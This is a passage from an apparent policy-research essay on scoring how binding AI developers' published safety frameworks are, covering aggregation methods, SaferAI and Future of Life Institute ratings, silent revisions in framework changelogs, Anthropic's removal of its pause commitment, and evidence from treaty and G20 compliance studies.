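Multiplying the weighted group scores penalizes a low score in any group, but the weights have no effect on the ranking because they combine into one constant, w₁w₂w₃, which multiplies every framework's total. Weights in a product affect the ranking only if they are exponents, as in the geometric mean.

### Where a commitment fails

A single weakness in a commitment's wording can leave the company free to do as it likes. The weakness could be a verb like "may", an exit that management can use at will or a threshold that the company defines for itself. A high score on one of these features can't make up for a very low score on another, so taking the minimum of the obligation, precision and exit scores is much more accurate than averaging them.

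Verifiability differs from the other three scores because an undetected breach still breaks the commitment. A company that takes its word seriously will keep a commitment that outsiders can't check. Framework A trails B only on verifiability, so A is more binding, though B may still be better for people who have to rely on it. A researcher can reflect both points by combining the other three scores and reporting verifiability alongside the result.

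Using the minimum has drawbacks too. It ignores every improvement except one to the lowest score, and random coding errors bias it downward. Suppose a commitment deserves 0.6 on each of four features, and a coder independently gives each feature 0.5 or 0.7 with equal probability. Over many codings, the mean of the four scores will average about 0.6, but the minimum will average about 0.51, because it is 0.5 unless all four scores are 0.7, which happens one time in sixteen. Using the minimum also assumes that 0.4 on precision leaves a company as much freedom as 0.4 on obligation, which nobody has tested.

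Hard gates are a compromise, and the study of document-reading software recommends using them alongside any total because neither kind of mean can express an absolute requirement. A researcher could count a commitment as non-binding if its main verb is "may" or if management can exit it at will, and give a number only to the rest. The study also recommends publishing the weights before scoring begins and testing plausible alternatives.

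Coders could also combine the features as they read, rather than by arithmetic. To apply the list of situations for testing escape clauses, they would have to consider the verb, the threshold and the exits together. This needs no feature weights, although the choice of situations has a similar effect to weighting.

Scoring a whole framework calls for a different rule from scoring a single commitment. An average over a fixed list of subjects makes more sense than a minimum, because a loose promise on staff training doesn't void a firm promise on security. With a minimum, one loose sentence about training would give a strict document a low score, and the company could raise the score by deleting that sentence.

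When two promises are alternative ways to reach the same goal, it makes sense to use the higher score, as Stelling and colleagues do in several places. For example, they score protection of models from theft in two ways and keep the higher result. One is a weighted average of the scores for the company's described measures and for its proof that they work, and the other is its score for outside verification. A company with detailed measures therefore loses no points for lacking outside verification.

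*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries' policies, shows how averaging can lower a score when a policy is added. On each policy topic, a country can earn up to 16 points for its policy frameworks, depending partly on whether they are binding. If the country has two frameworks, its score is their mean. A country with one framework of full reach worth 14 points would drop to 10 by adding guidance worth 6, although the older framework still applied in full. An AI developer scored this way could lose points by publishing a loose companion document.

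### Letting the data set the weights

Researchers can also treat the quality they want to measure as a hidden quantity and estimate it from visible features, as an examiner estimates ability from answers. Dür, Baccini and Elsig (2014), in *The design of international trade agreements*, did this for the depth of trade agreements in their DESTA dataset. They used 48 yes-or-no variables about provisions on subjects such as services, investment and intellectual property. In models of this family, the chance that an agreement contains a given provision is:

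P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the depth of the agreement, b is how deep an agreement usually has to be before it includes the provision, and a is how sharply the provision separates deep agreements from shallow ones. If a is 1, an agreement of depth 1 has a 73 per cent chance of containing a provision with b = 0 and a 27 per cent chance of containing one with b = 2. The program finds the values that best fit the pattern of provisions across all agreements, so a rare and demanding provision can provide more information about an agreement's depth than a common one.

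Dür and colleagues call their model a Rasch model and say it lets provisions differ in how well they discriminate. Textbooks usually reserve that name for the version in which the discrimination parameter a is the same for every provision, which ranks agreements only by how many provisions they contain.

They also made a simple index that gives one point for each of seven provisions. It correlates at 0.90 with the model's estimates. A third measure, from a different statistical method, correlates with the other two at only about 0.64. The simple count therefore matched the model more closely than the two statistical methods matched each other, which is a good argument for starting with the count.

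The approach is attractive for safety frameworks because researchers don't have to invent weights, but there are too few frameworks. Dür and colleagues had 587 agreements for 48 variables, while SaferAI has twelve frameworks for 65 criteria. The OECD handbook warns against this kind of analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators. Researchers could treat each commitment as a case instead, but Zhu's corpus repeats some promises, so its 710 instances provide less information than 710 distinct commitments would.

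A model that assumes a single hidden quantity could also measure the wrong one. Baccini and colleagues found that deeper trade agreements contain more escape clauses, so a one-dimensional model that included those clauses would probably treat them as a sign of depth. Dür and colleagues left flexibility and enforcement out of their measure of depth. Safety frameworks could have the same problem. A long document by a large legal team may contain more firm promises, numbers and escape clauses, and the model might then measure how thorough the document is instead of how binding it is.

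### Why ratings of the same company disagree

The composite scores that investors use can contradict each other. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings, which estimate the chance of default, correlate at 0.99 between agencies.

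Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out why the agencies' ratings disagreed. They then estimated how each agency turned its category scores into a rating, and divided the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
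| Scope | One agency includes lobbying, another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weights | Both include labour practices and lobbying but rank their importance differently | 6% |

If AI ratings follow this pattern, weights are the smallest part of the problem. Agreeing on the questions, and on what evidence answers them, would help much more than agreeing on weights. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its frameworks domain, which reduces differences of scope there, but its reviewers still make their own measurements.

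The 6 per cent figure doesn't show that the rule for combining scores is unimportant. Berg and colleagues modelled every agency's rating as a weighted average, which reproduced the ratings with 79 to 99 per cent accuracy. Because the agencies all seem to average, the result doesn't apply to choosing between averages and minimums, a choice that reversed the order of frameworks A and B.

They also found a halo effect, in which a company that did well in one of an agency's categories tended to do well in that agency's others. This effect explained 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. A similar effect might occur in SaferAI's ratings, because one researcher made the initial scores for three of the four dimensions. Removing the company names and scoring all twelve companies on one criterion before starting the next would reduce the risk.

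Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose ending the disagreement among ESG ratings by making every agency use the same method. They argue that this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate, and would discourage research into better ones. The same argument applies to AI frameworks, where the measures are much newer.

### What SaferAI's total measures

Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will", so their total partly reflects how firm the wording is. It also reflects how many risk management topics a framework covers and in how much detail. The criteria include whether the company has an executive risk officer and whether its leaders set a strong tone on risk, but none is specifically about how easily the company can amend or suspend the framework.

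A single score can't separate how many criteria a company addresses from how firmly it commits to them. Suppose company C addresses 80 per cent of the criteria, but always in discretionary wording that promises almost nothing and scores 25. Company D addresses only 20 per cent, with complete and firm commitments that score 100. If all criteria count equally and unaddressed ones score zero, both companies score 20.

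*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) warns of the same problem in scores for countries' laws, since two countries can get the same total through different strengths. It recommends starting comparisons with the category results. That wouldn't be enough here, because each of SaferAI's criteria already mixes firmness and coverage.

SaferAI scores whether a developer has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. This matters less for measuring bindingness. A developer can score well for setting a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit by an incompetent auditor, but either promise could still be tightly binding.

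The other two instruments don't measure bindingness either. Clear and precise language is one of the 21 indicators in Alaga and colleagues' rubric, which also covers the company's funding, competence and incentives. Most of the Future of Life Institute's overall grade concerns matters outside the framework.

Other researchers could separate firmness from coverage fairly easily by grading how binding the passages SaferAI quotes are, without looking at the original scores. Each company would then have one figure for the share of criteria it addresses and another for how firmly it commits to those criteria. C would get 80 per cent for coverage and close to zero for firmness, and D would get 20 per cent for coverage and 100 per cent for firmness.

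## What the scores show across developers and versions

SaferAI's study is the widest comparison of safety frameworks so far, because Stelling and colleagues applied the same 65 criteria to all twelve developers that had published one. Total scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, and no company reached 50 per cent on any of the four dimensions.

| Developer | Total | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification |
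|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
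| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |

Many of these scores are for texts that the companies have since replaced. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and the frameworks from Meta, OpenAI and xAI dated February, April and August 2025. The versions that Zhu collected up to July 2026 include successors to all of these except OpenAI's, as well as new versions from Microsoft and Naver. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so these totals are no longer SaferAI's latest.

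Stelling and colleagues think low totals are natural, because they measured a young industry against practices that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop. To estimate what AI companies could achieve now, they took the highest score any developer earned on each criterion and combined those scores using the usual weights. The result, which they call the peer ceiling, is 54 per cent, three times the median.

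The ceiling is probably too high because it uses the highest score on each criterion, including any that are too generous. If each of the twelve developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting too generous a score on a criterion, the chance that at least one does is 72 per cent (1 − 0.9¹²). Some of the best scores also come from companies that may never have to act on their promises. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the leader is a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish.

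The gap between ordinary and best practice is largest in governance, where the median is 20 per cent and the ceiling is 75. Companies could copy risk committees, risk officers and internal audits from banks. The ceiling for risk analysis is only 39 per cent, perhaps because nobody has yet worked out good methods. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, ranks third because of its governance score; its scores on the other three dimensions average just under 20 per cent.

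Scores were especially low for defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. A full definition combines severity with probability, for example a less than 1 per cent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Meta scored highest at 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13. Meta described the catastrophes it wants to prevent, and OpenAI and xAI gave figures for deaths and damage, but no company stated what probability of catastrophe it would consider unacceptable. A company could therefore set its limit at one in ten or one in a million without contradicting its framework.

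The criterion on pausing development comes closest to measuring bindingness, but commitments that differ widely in how much they oblige a developer can get the same score on it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI share the highest score, 50 per cent. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" at its critical thresholds until safeguards are adequate, whereas xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down.

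### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded companies' safety frameworks in summer 2026, using evidence up to 3 June. For the five companies in both studies, the reviewers often had a newer version of the framework than SaferAI did.

| Developer | Text SaferAI scored | SaferAI total | Newest text by 3 June 2026 | Institute's frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
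| Anthropic | Version 2.2, May 2025 | 34% | Version 3.3, May 2026 | B- |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | 33% | The same | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | 20% | Version 3.1, April 2026 | C |
| Meta | Version 1.1, February 2025 | 21% | Version 2, April 2026 | C- |
| xAI | August 2025 | 16% | December 2025 | D |

The two rankings differ only on Meta and Google DeepMind. The institute also graded four companies that have no published framework. DeepSeek and Mistral received an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having safety teams. The D- is only one step below the grade of xAI, which has a framework. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, since their customers decide which safety controls to add (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

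AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of what companies do to avert catastrophic risks, puts Meta much further behind Google DeepMind than Stelling and colleagues do. They report that it gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent overall and Meta 5 per cent. They attribute the difference between the two assessments to their own focus on explicit commitments, which leaves out safety research and model cards. Meta's framework commits the company more explicitly to modelling how harm could occur and to monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary".

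Even within SaferAI's scheme, the order of Meta and Google DeepMind depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Meta leads on three of the four, but Google DeepMind is seven points ahead on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and security. If risk treatment made up a third of the total instead of a quarter, with the other three sharing the rest equally, Google DeepMind would narrowly lead. The scores show only that SaferAI found the two frameworks about equally thorough.

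Absolute scores vary even more than rankings, so a score means little without the list of practices behind it. In an earlier exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies' safety policies against a different list of best practices, and gave Anthropic 82 per cent and Amazon 58. SaferAI gave them 34 and 18. Both assessments put Anthropic ahead and rated Amazon strong on security, where SaferAI gave it 74 per cent, the highest score of any developer.

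Totals are also a poor way to follow one company over time. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes an earlier SaferAI round from July 2025, also with 65 criteria, in which xAI scored 18 per cent, Google DeepMind 20 and Meta 22. xAI then softened many of its verbs and fell by two points. Stelling and colleagues list five changes in Google DeepMind's version 3.0 that lowered individual scores, yet the company's total stayed at 20, perhaps because the new version also covered more risks. Meta lost a point without publishing a new version. A change of one or two points could therefore be noise, and a steady total can hide both gains and losses.

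### What happens to promises when companies revise

Zhu avoids this problem by following each commitment from one version to the next. In twelve revisions by seven developers, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75 per cent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

That figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. Counting those as changes lowers the share that weakened something to 48 per cent. The original figure also leaves out commitments that didn't change. Of the more than 530 commitments Zhu traced from earlier versions, about 43 per cent weakened, disappeared or moved. The original share is still 70 per cent without the commitments that became stricter in one respect and looser in another, and it stays between 67 and 78 per cent when any one of the seven companies is left out.

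| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not clearly identified in the developer's account | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% (45–66) | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% (42–71) | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% (58–87) | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% (65–95) | 62% |
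| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% (57–76) | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% (56–76) | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% (31–66) | 11% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% (51–85) | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, February 2025 to June 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published | No account published |

Meta's revision and Google DeepMind's latest one strengthened more existing promises than they weakened. Meta also added 57 promises, far more than any other company added in one revision. These counts give every change equal weight, but one of Meta's eleven weakenings, from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, probably matters more than many of the additions.

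### The silent revision rate

The last two columns of the table are Zhu's silent revision rate, the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's own changelog or announcement. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

strict rate = (changes not mentioned + changes partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = changes not mentioned / all material changes

Microsoft only partly announced a change to the timing of its reviews. It wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but not that the gap between reviews had doubled from six months to twelve. Meta's move to "Deploy with mitigations" counts as fully announced because Meta quoted the old and new wording in its change log.

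Over the eight revisions that came with an account, the strict rate is 64 per cent (252 of 392 changes) and the lenient rate 30 per cent (118 of 392). The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 59 to 69 and from 26 to 35. Zhu calculates them with the Wilson formula, in which p is the rate, n the number of changes and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Microsoft's revision shows why the Wilson interval is useful. Eighteen of its 21 changes, or 86 per cent, were not clearly identified. The simpler textbook interval would run from 71 to 101 per cent, with an impossible upper limit, while the Wilson interval runs from 65 to 95 per cent.

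Zhu's eight revisions come from the ten that had an account but no full mark-up, and they were not drawn at random. Zhu therefore uses the intervals to show how much the rate could have differed by chance if companies had revised in the same way again. The formula also assumes that each change is independent of the others. But one changelog covers a whole revision, and a careless author can leave out twenty changes at once, so the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals don't account for coding mistakes either.

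The rate also leaves out the least and the most open revisions. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu gives it no rate. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 per cent and the lenient rate to 43. For five other revisions, Anthropic published a full marked-up comparison, and Zhu sets their rate at zero because a reader can see every edit. Zhu checked one of these and found five material changes, all marked. A reader could not have clearly identified two of the five from the changelog and version history alone.

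Longer accounts of what changed in a revision don't seem to help readers much. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0, but a reader still could not have clearly identified 67 per cent of the changes. Google DeepMind published 358 words about version 3.1, and the figure was 48 per cent. Accounts with more separate entries tended to leave fewer changes unclear, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

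Weakenings were harder to spot than strengthenings. On the strict count, readers could not clearly identify 70 per cent of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52 per cent of strengthenings (28 of 54), and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient count the shares were 33 and 30 per cent, so developers were about as likely to leave out a strengthening entirely as a weakening. But they more often mentioned the subject of a weakening without making clear that the promise had become looser. This difference depends on the distinction between "announced" and "partly announced", where Zhu's coders agreed least, so it is less certain than the 75 per cent figure for the direction of change.

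Zhu doesn't infer that companies were hiding anything. The people who write a changelog may be proud of the new measures and describe the rest by theme. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within thirty days, but not to list the changes. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 per cent for the five after it. This is no evidence of improvement, but eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed.

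### Anthropic's third policy

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published on 24 February 2026, contains more material changes than any other revision in Zhu's corpus. Earlier versions described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. GovAI points out that this implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed that language and divided its safeguards into those it will keep regardless of what its rivals do and those it recommends to the whole industry.

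The first group includes the protections Anthropic calls ASL-3, such as filters and security controls for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model. Anthropic will "strive to advance" these recommendations but doesn't promise to follow them on its own. It also introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it says are not "hard commitments".

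Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argues that the old policy gave it a motive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting this could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, adds that the highest security level in the scheme Anthropic uses isn't currently achievable.

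Anthropic had never promised to pause in all circumstances. Its 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic replaced this with its broader clause on rivals without equivalent safeguards. A coder can find out what the third version changed by applying the second and third versions to the same situations.

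| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic has a highly capable model, and it cannot show that the risk is contained | Hold the model back | Delay development and release while its lead lasts |
| Rivals have similar models and better safeguards | Hold the model back until its own safeguards are adequate | Make a significant effort to match them, if the cost is comparable |
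| Rivals have similar models and weaker safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | May proceed, but must explain the decision in a Risk Report |
| Rivals drop their protections against weapons misuse | May lower its own | Must keep its ASL-3 protections |

The new policy is looser in the first situation, because the delay ends when Anthropic loses its lead. It is clearly looser in the second, where the old escape clause would not have applied. In the third, the comparison depends on how a reader weighs a duty to lobby against a duty to publish, although outsiders can check publication more easily. The new policy is firmer in the last. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a Risk Report if the decision relies partly on comparing Anthropic's risk with that of its rivals.

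This revision looks much larger on some measures than on others. Zhu found that 56 of the 69 commitments in version 2.2 weakened, disappeared or moved. The pause criterion makes up 3.25 per cent of SaferAI's total score, so a fall from 50 to zero on it would lower Anthropic's total by only 1.6 points. Anthropic still has the institute's best grade for safety frameworks, even though the institute's reviewers had seen the new policy and severely criticised it.

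One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to the company is to reverse it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in the institute's summary that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The reviewers' reading of the text is still correct on the main point, because Anthropic did give up a commitment that would have stopped it in some circumstances.

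The claim that other companies followed Anthropic is weaker. The reviewers also criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for loosening their pause commitments. But OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025 and Google DeepMind published version 3.0 that September, both before Anthropic's revision. Only Meta's new framework came afterwards. Anthropic's wider escape clause of October 2024 could more plausibly have influenced the others, though nobody has shown that they copied it.

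GovAI's researchers began with a negative view of the revision and became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better for a company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it won't follow. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, which would not react the same way to a report of excessive risk from a company that carries on. The researchers would have liked more firm promises, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models.

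### Adaptation or retreat

Companies should revise their frameworks as they learn, and some revisions will rightly make a promise looser. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may find it set a threshold badly. A change is an adaptation if the company has found a better way to keep risk at the level it had already accepted, and a retreat if the company now accepts more risk. Both can lower a bindingness score by the same amount.

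Anthropic's Roadmap has a fairly clear case of adaptation, in which the company learned something about a safeguard and published what it had learned. Anthropic explained in its public log of changes that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated computer networks would be feasible within one or two years. It would still complete the first phase of that work, to be more confident about the answer. Anthropic gave up little by doing this, though, because the Roadmap's goals were never binding.

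The reasons for version 3 are harder to classify. If Karnofsky is right that the strictest security isn't possible yet, the old policy would have given Anthropic a reason to pause before building a model that needed it. Anthropic could have rewritten the security standard and kept the pause, which would have been an adaptation. Instead it removed both, which left it free to build the model without that security.

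The argument about incentives is better evidence of learning, since a rule that tempts a company to misjudge its own models is a bad rule. But instead of weakening its promise, Anthropic could have let an outside body decide when a model had crossed a threshold. That would have removed the temptation while keeping the consequence of crossing it. GovAI reports Anthropic's view that no well-established organisations exist to provide broad external review, and replies that the company could have helped create them by committing to work with them.

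The real disagreement is over the remaining argument, that it would do no good for Anthropic to stop while its competitors continue. That argument gives no reason to believe Anthropic's models are safer than it had thought, so version 3 is a retreat on the definition above. Version 3 could still be the right decision if a pause by Anthropic would hand the lead to less careful companies. Anthropic's position at the top of both rankings gives the argument about competitors some support, but neither ranking measures what its rivals would do if it paused. Anthropic also has a strong commercial interest in believing that it shouldn't stop.

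Stelling and colleagues are most concerned about unexplained changes made shortly before an important release. Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring its policy "before we reach these higher levels" of capability. Giving the public notice before the promise was due is better than breaking it without warning, but it also means that the old promise was never tested at those levels.

Anthropic had loosened the same promise once before, with much less public attention. In the first version, it committed to pausing or delaying whenever its ability to build models outstripped its ability to make them safe. In October 2024 it replaced this with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the stricter safeguards in place immediately, but kept a narrower promise to pause training. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Most of the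 criticism came sixteen months later, when Anthropic openly explained why it was giving up the pause. A scorer who compared the two texts in 2024 could have reported the first loosening.

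## Whether firmer and more precise commitments are better kept

Most people who read a bindingness score want to know what a company will do, but the score only describes what the company wrote. To be useful to them, it needs predictive validity, which here means that it predicts the company's conduct. If developers with firm wording behave no differently from developers with loose wording, even an accurate score would not help anyone decide which company to trust.

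Two problems distort a simple comparison of how often firm and loose promises are kept. Authors may promise firmly only what they already intend to do, and this selection problem makes firm wording look more effective than it is. Loose promises are also hard to break, which makes them look well kept. Because the two errors work in opposite directions, the comparison could favour either kind of promise, whatever the real effect of the wording.

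### Treaties that require little

In the early 1990s several scholars of international law reported that states keep most of their treaties, even though other states rarely punish violations. The scholars blamed the violations mainly on unclear texts, weak governments and unforeseen events. If they were right, clearer wording should improve compliance even without penalties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but not that penalties were unimportant. They imagine a school board member who counts as many wrong notes at concerts in a district with plenty of rehearsals as in one that has cut them, and concludes that rehearsing is a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier music. States also choose which treaties to make, and seldom spend years negotiating one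 they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

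Downs and colleagues' examples mostly fit this argument. The SALT II arms treaty left room for nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, and most cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, was much more ambitious, and its members broke it often. Some of its terms, such as "naval base", were undefined, but states also broke its exact limits. For example, the United States could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the two it built were closer to 36,000. There are exceptions, such as the deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War, which had little enforcement behind them. Downs and colleagues doubt that these cuts count as exceptions, because the Soviet system that would have resisted them was disappearing.

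A commitment's depth, meaning how much it requires a company to change what it does, is separate from how binding it is. "We will test every model for biological risks before release" is tightly binding, but it requires nothing new of a company that already runs those tests. Even ten years of keeping this promise would be very little evidence about the effect of the word "will".

### Whether signing changes anything

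The best-known attempt to separate a commitment's effect from the intentions behind it concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Members that accept this article promise not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary transactions such as imports. Each government decides when to accept, and none can formally withdraw its acceptance.

Beth Simmons, in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), found that countries that had accepted Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than similar countries that had not. She argued that changing its mind later does more harm to a government's reputation if it has made a public legal promise.

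Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries had restrictions in 26 per cent of yearly observations after they signed, compared with 76 per cent of observations without a signature. But much of the change came before countries signed. Over the preceding four years, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, partly because the Fund encourages members to sign once they have removed their restrictions.

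Von Stein then used a statistical model that tries to allow for unmeasured causes of both signing and good behaviour, such as a government's belief in open markets. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them, and had almost no effect after that. On this account, signing mainly screens countries, because governments that don't intend to comply are unlikely to sign.

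Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that most of the fall in the estimate came from other changes to the model, such as how it handled the time since a country's last restriction. When they removed only the correction for selection, the estimate for countries a year past their last restriction rose just from 13 to 16 points. They also paired 42 to 47 of the signatories with non-signatories that had the same recent record of restrictions and were similar in other ways, such as openness to foreign capital. Signatories were 24 points less likely to have restrictions the year after signing, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 43 points.

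The dispute remains partly open, because matching can't correct for something nobody measured and 4 to 43 is a wide range. But Simmons and Hopkins make a good point about the choice in von Stein's title, which is that a treaty can both screen and constrain, because a government that meant its promise may still be tempted to break it later.

A score can predict conduct even if firm promises don't constrain developers, because the ones that write "we will not release" may be those that were already cautious. But persuading companies to write firmer frameworks improves their conduct only if the wording constrains them. If it doesn't, a promise can also stop predicting conduct when circumstances change. If a company promised to pause because it expected never to need to, the promise is a good guide to its behaviour until a pause becomes expensive.

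### Summit promises

The University of Toronto researchers who track the G7 and G20 have the most data on both how commitments are worded and whether they are kept. They grade each commitment as high or low binding, mainly by its verb, and separately score whether each member kept it. They give +1 for full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for failure, then convert the scores to a percentage.

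| Commitments | Number | High binding | Low binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summit of 1996 | 21 | 78% | 60% |
| G7 summit of 2025, interim scores | 20 | 78% | 35% as published, probably about 70% |
| G7 climate commitments since 1985 | 92 | 75% | 72% |
| G20 climate commitments | 21 | 77% | About 67% |

The first two rows come from the Global Governance Program's manual, which reports 78 per cent compliance for high-binding promises in 2025 and 35 per cent for low-binding ones. The 35 is probably a mistake. The manual's method halves the scores of low-binding promises to calculate an adjusted total, and 35 looks like the halved figure. Average compliance for all 20 promises was 75 per cent, so the eight low-binding ones must have averaged about 70. The real gap would then be about 8 points instead of 43.

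The climate figures are from Kirton, Warren and Rapson (2021), in *Creating Compliance with G20 and G7 Climate Change Commitments*. Only seven of the G20 promises they compared were high binding, so one or two could account for much of the gap. The paper is also inconsistent, because its introduction lists low-binding wording among the factors associated with better G20 compliance.

A larger study by Kirton and Rapson, *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, covers 277 commitments from 2008 to 2018. After allowing for economic size, year and other features of the commitments, compliance was about 12 points higher for promises using words like "pledge" than for those using words like "support". Compliance was 15 points lower for promises that included a specific date. The researchers warn against assuming that the wording caused either difference, and the factors in their analysis together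 explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in compliance.

The study has 5,407 scores but only 277 pieces of wording to compare. Each promise has about twenty scores, one for each G20 member, and all the members signed the same words.

Rapson and Kirton (2024) later repeated their analysis with 7,940 scores in *AI for Global Governance*. They report that strong wording raised the chance of compliance by 37 per cent, while mentioning a date lowered it by 40 per cent and mentioning money lowered it by 55 per cent. These must be changes in the odds, because some of the study's other effects would otherwise push probabilities above 100 per cent. The table shows what these changes would mean for a promise with a 54 per cent chance of full compliance, the G20's historical average.

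| Feature of the promise | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|
| Typical promise | 54% |
| Stronger verb | 62% |
| Specific date | 41% |
| Sum of money | 35% |

In the G20, obligation seems to raise compliance and precision seems to lower it. The result on precision has at least two possible explanations. Leaders may attach dates and sums to their most demanding promises, which would be harder to keep however they were worded. A date also makes failure easier to see.

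Kulik's *G7 France*, however, reports that the gender equality commitments with the lowest compliance were the broad ones. Compliance was among the highest for commitments that included an implementation target or a sum of money. The evidence therefore does not show that precision makes promises fail. The G20 climate study found better compliance with deadlines of six months or less, which suggests that a near date may work differently from a distant one.

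Wording also matters less than other factors. Rapson and Kirton trained a program that predicted 86 per cent of held-out G20 results correctly, but it also used information about the country, the subject, the economy and past compliance. A bindingness score is useful only if it improves on such predictions. For AI companies, a simple baseline would be to predict that each developer will do what it did last year.

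### Election pledges, court orders and corporate emissions

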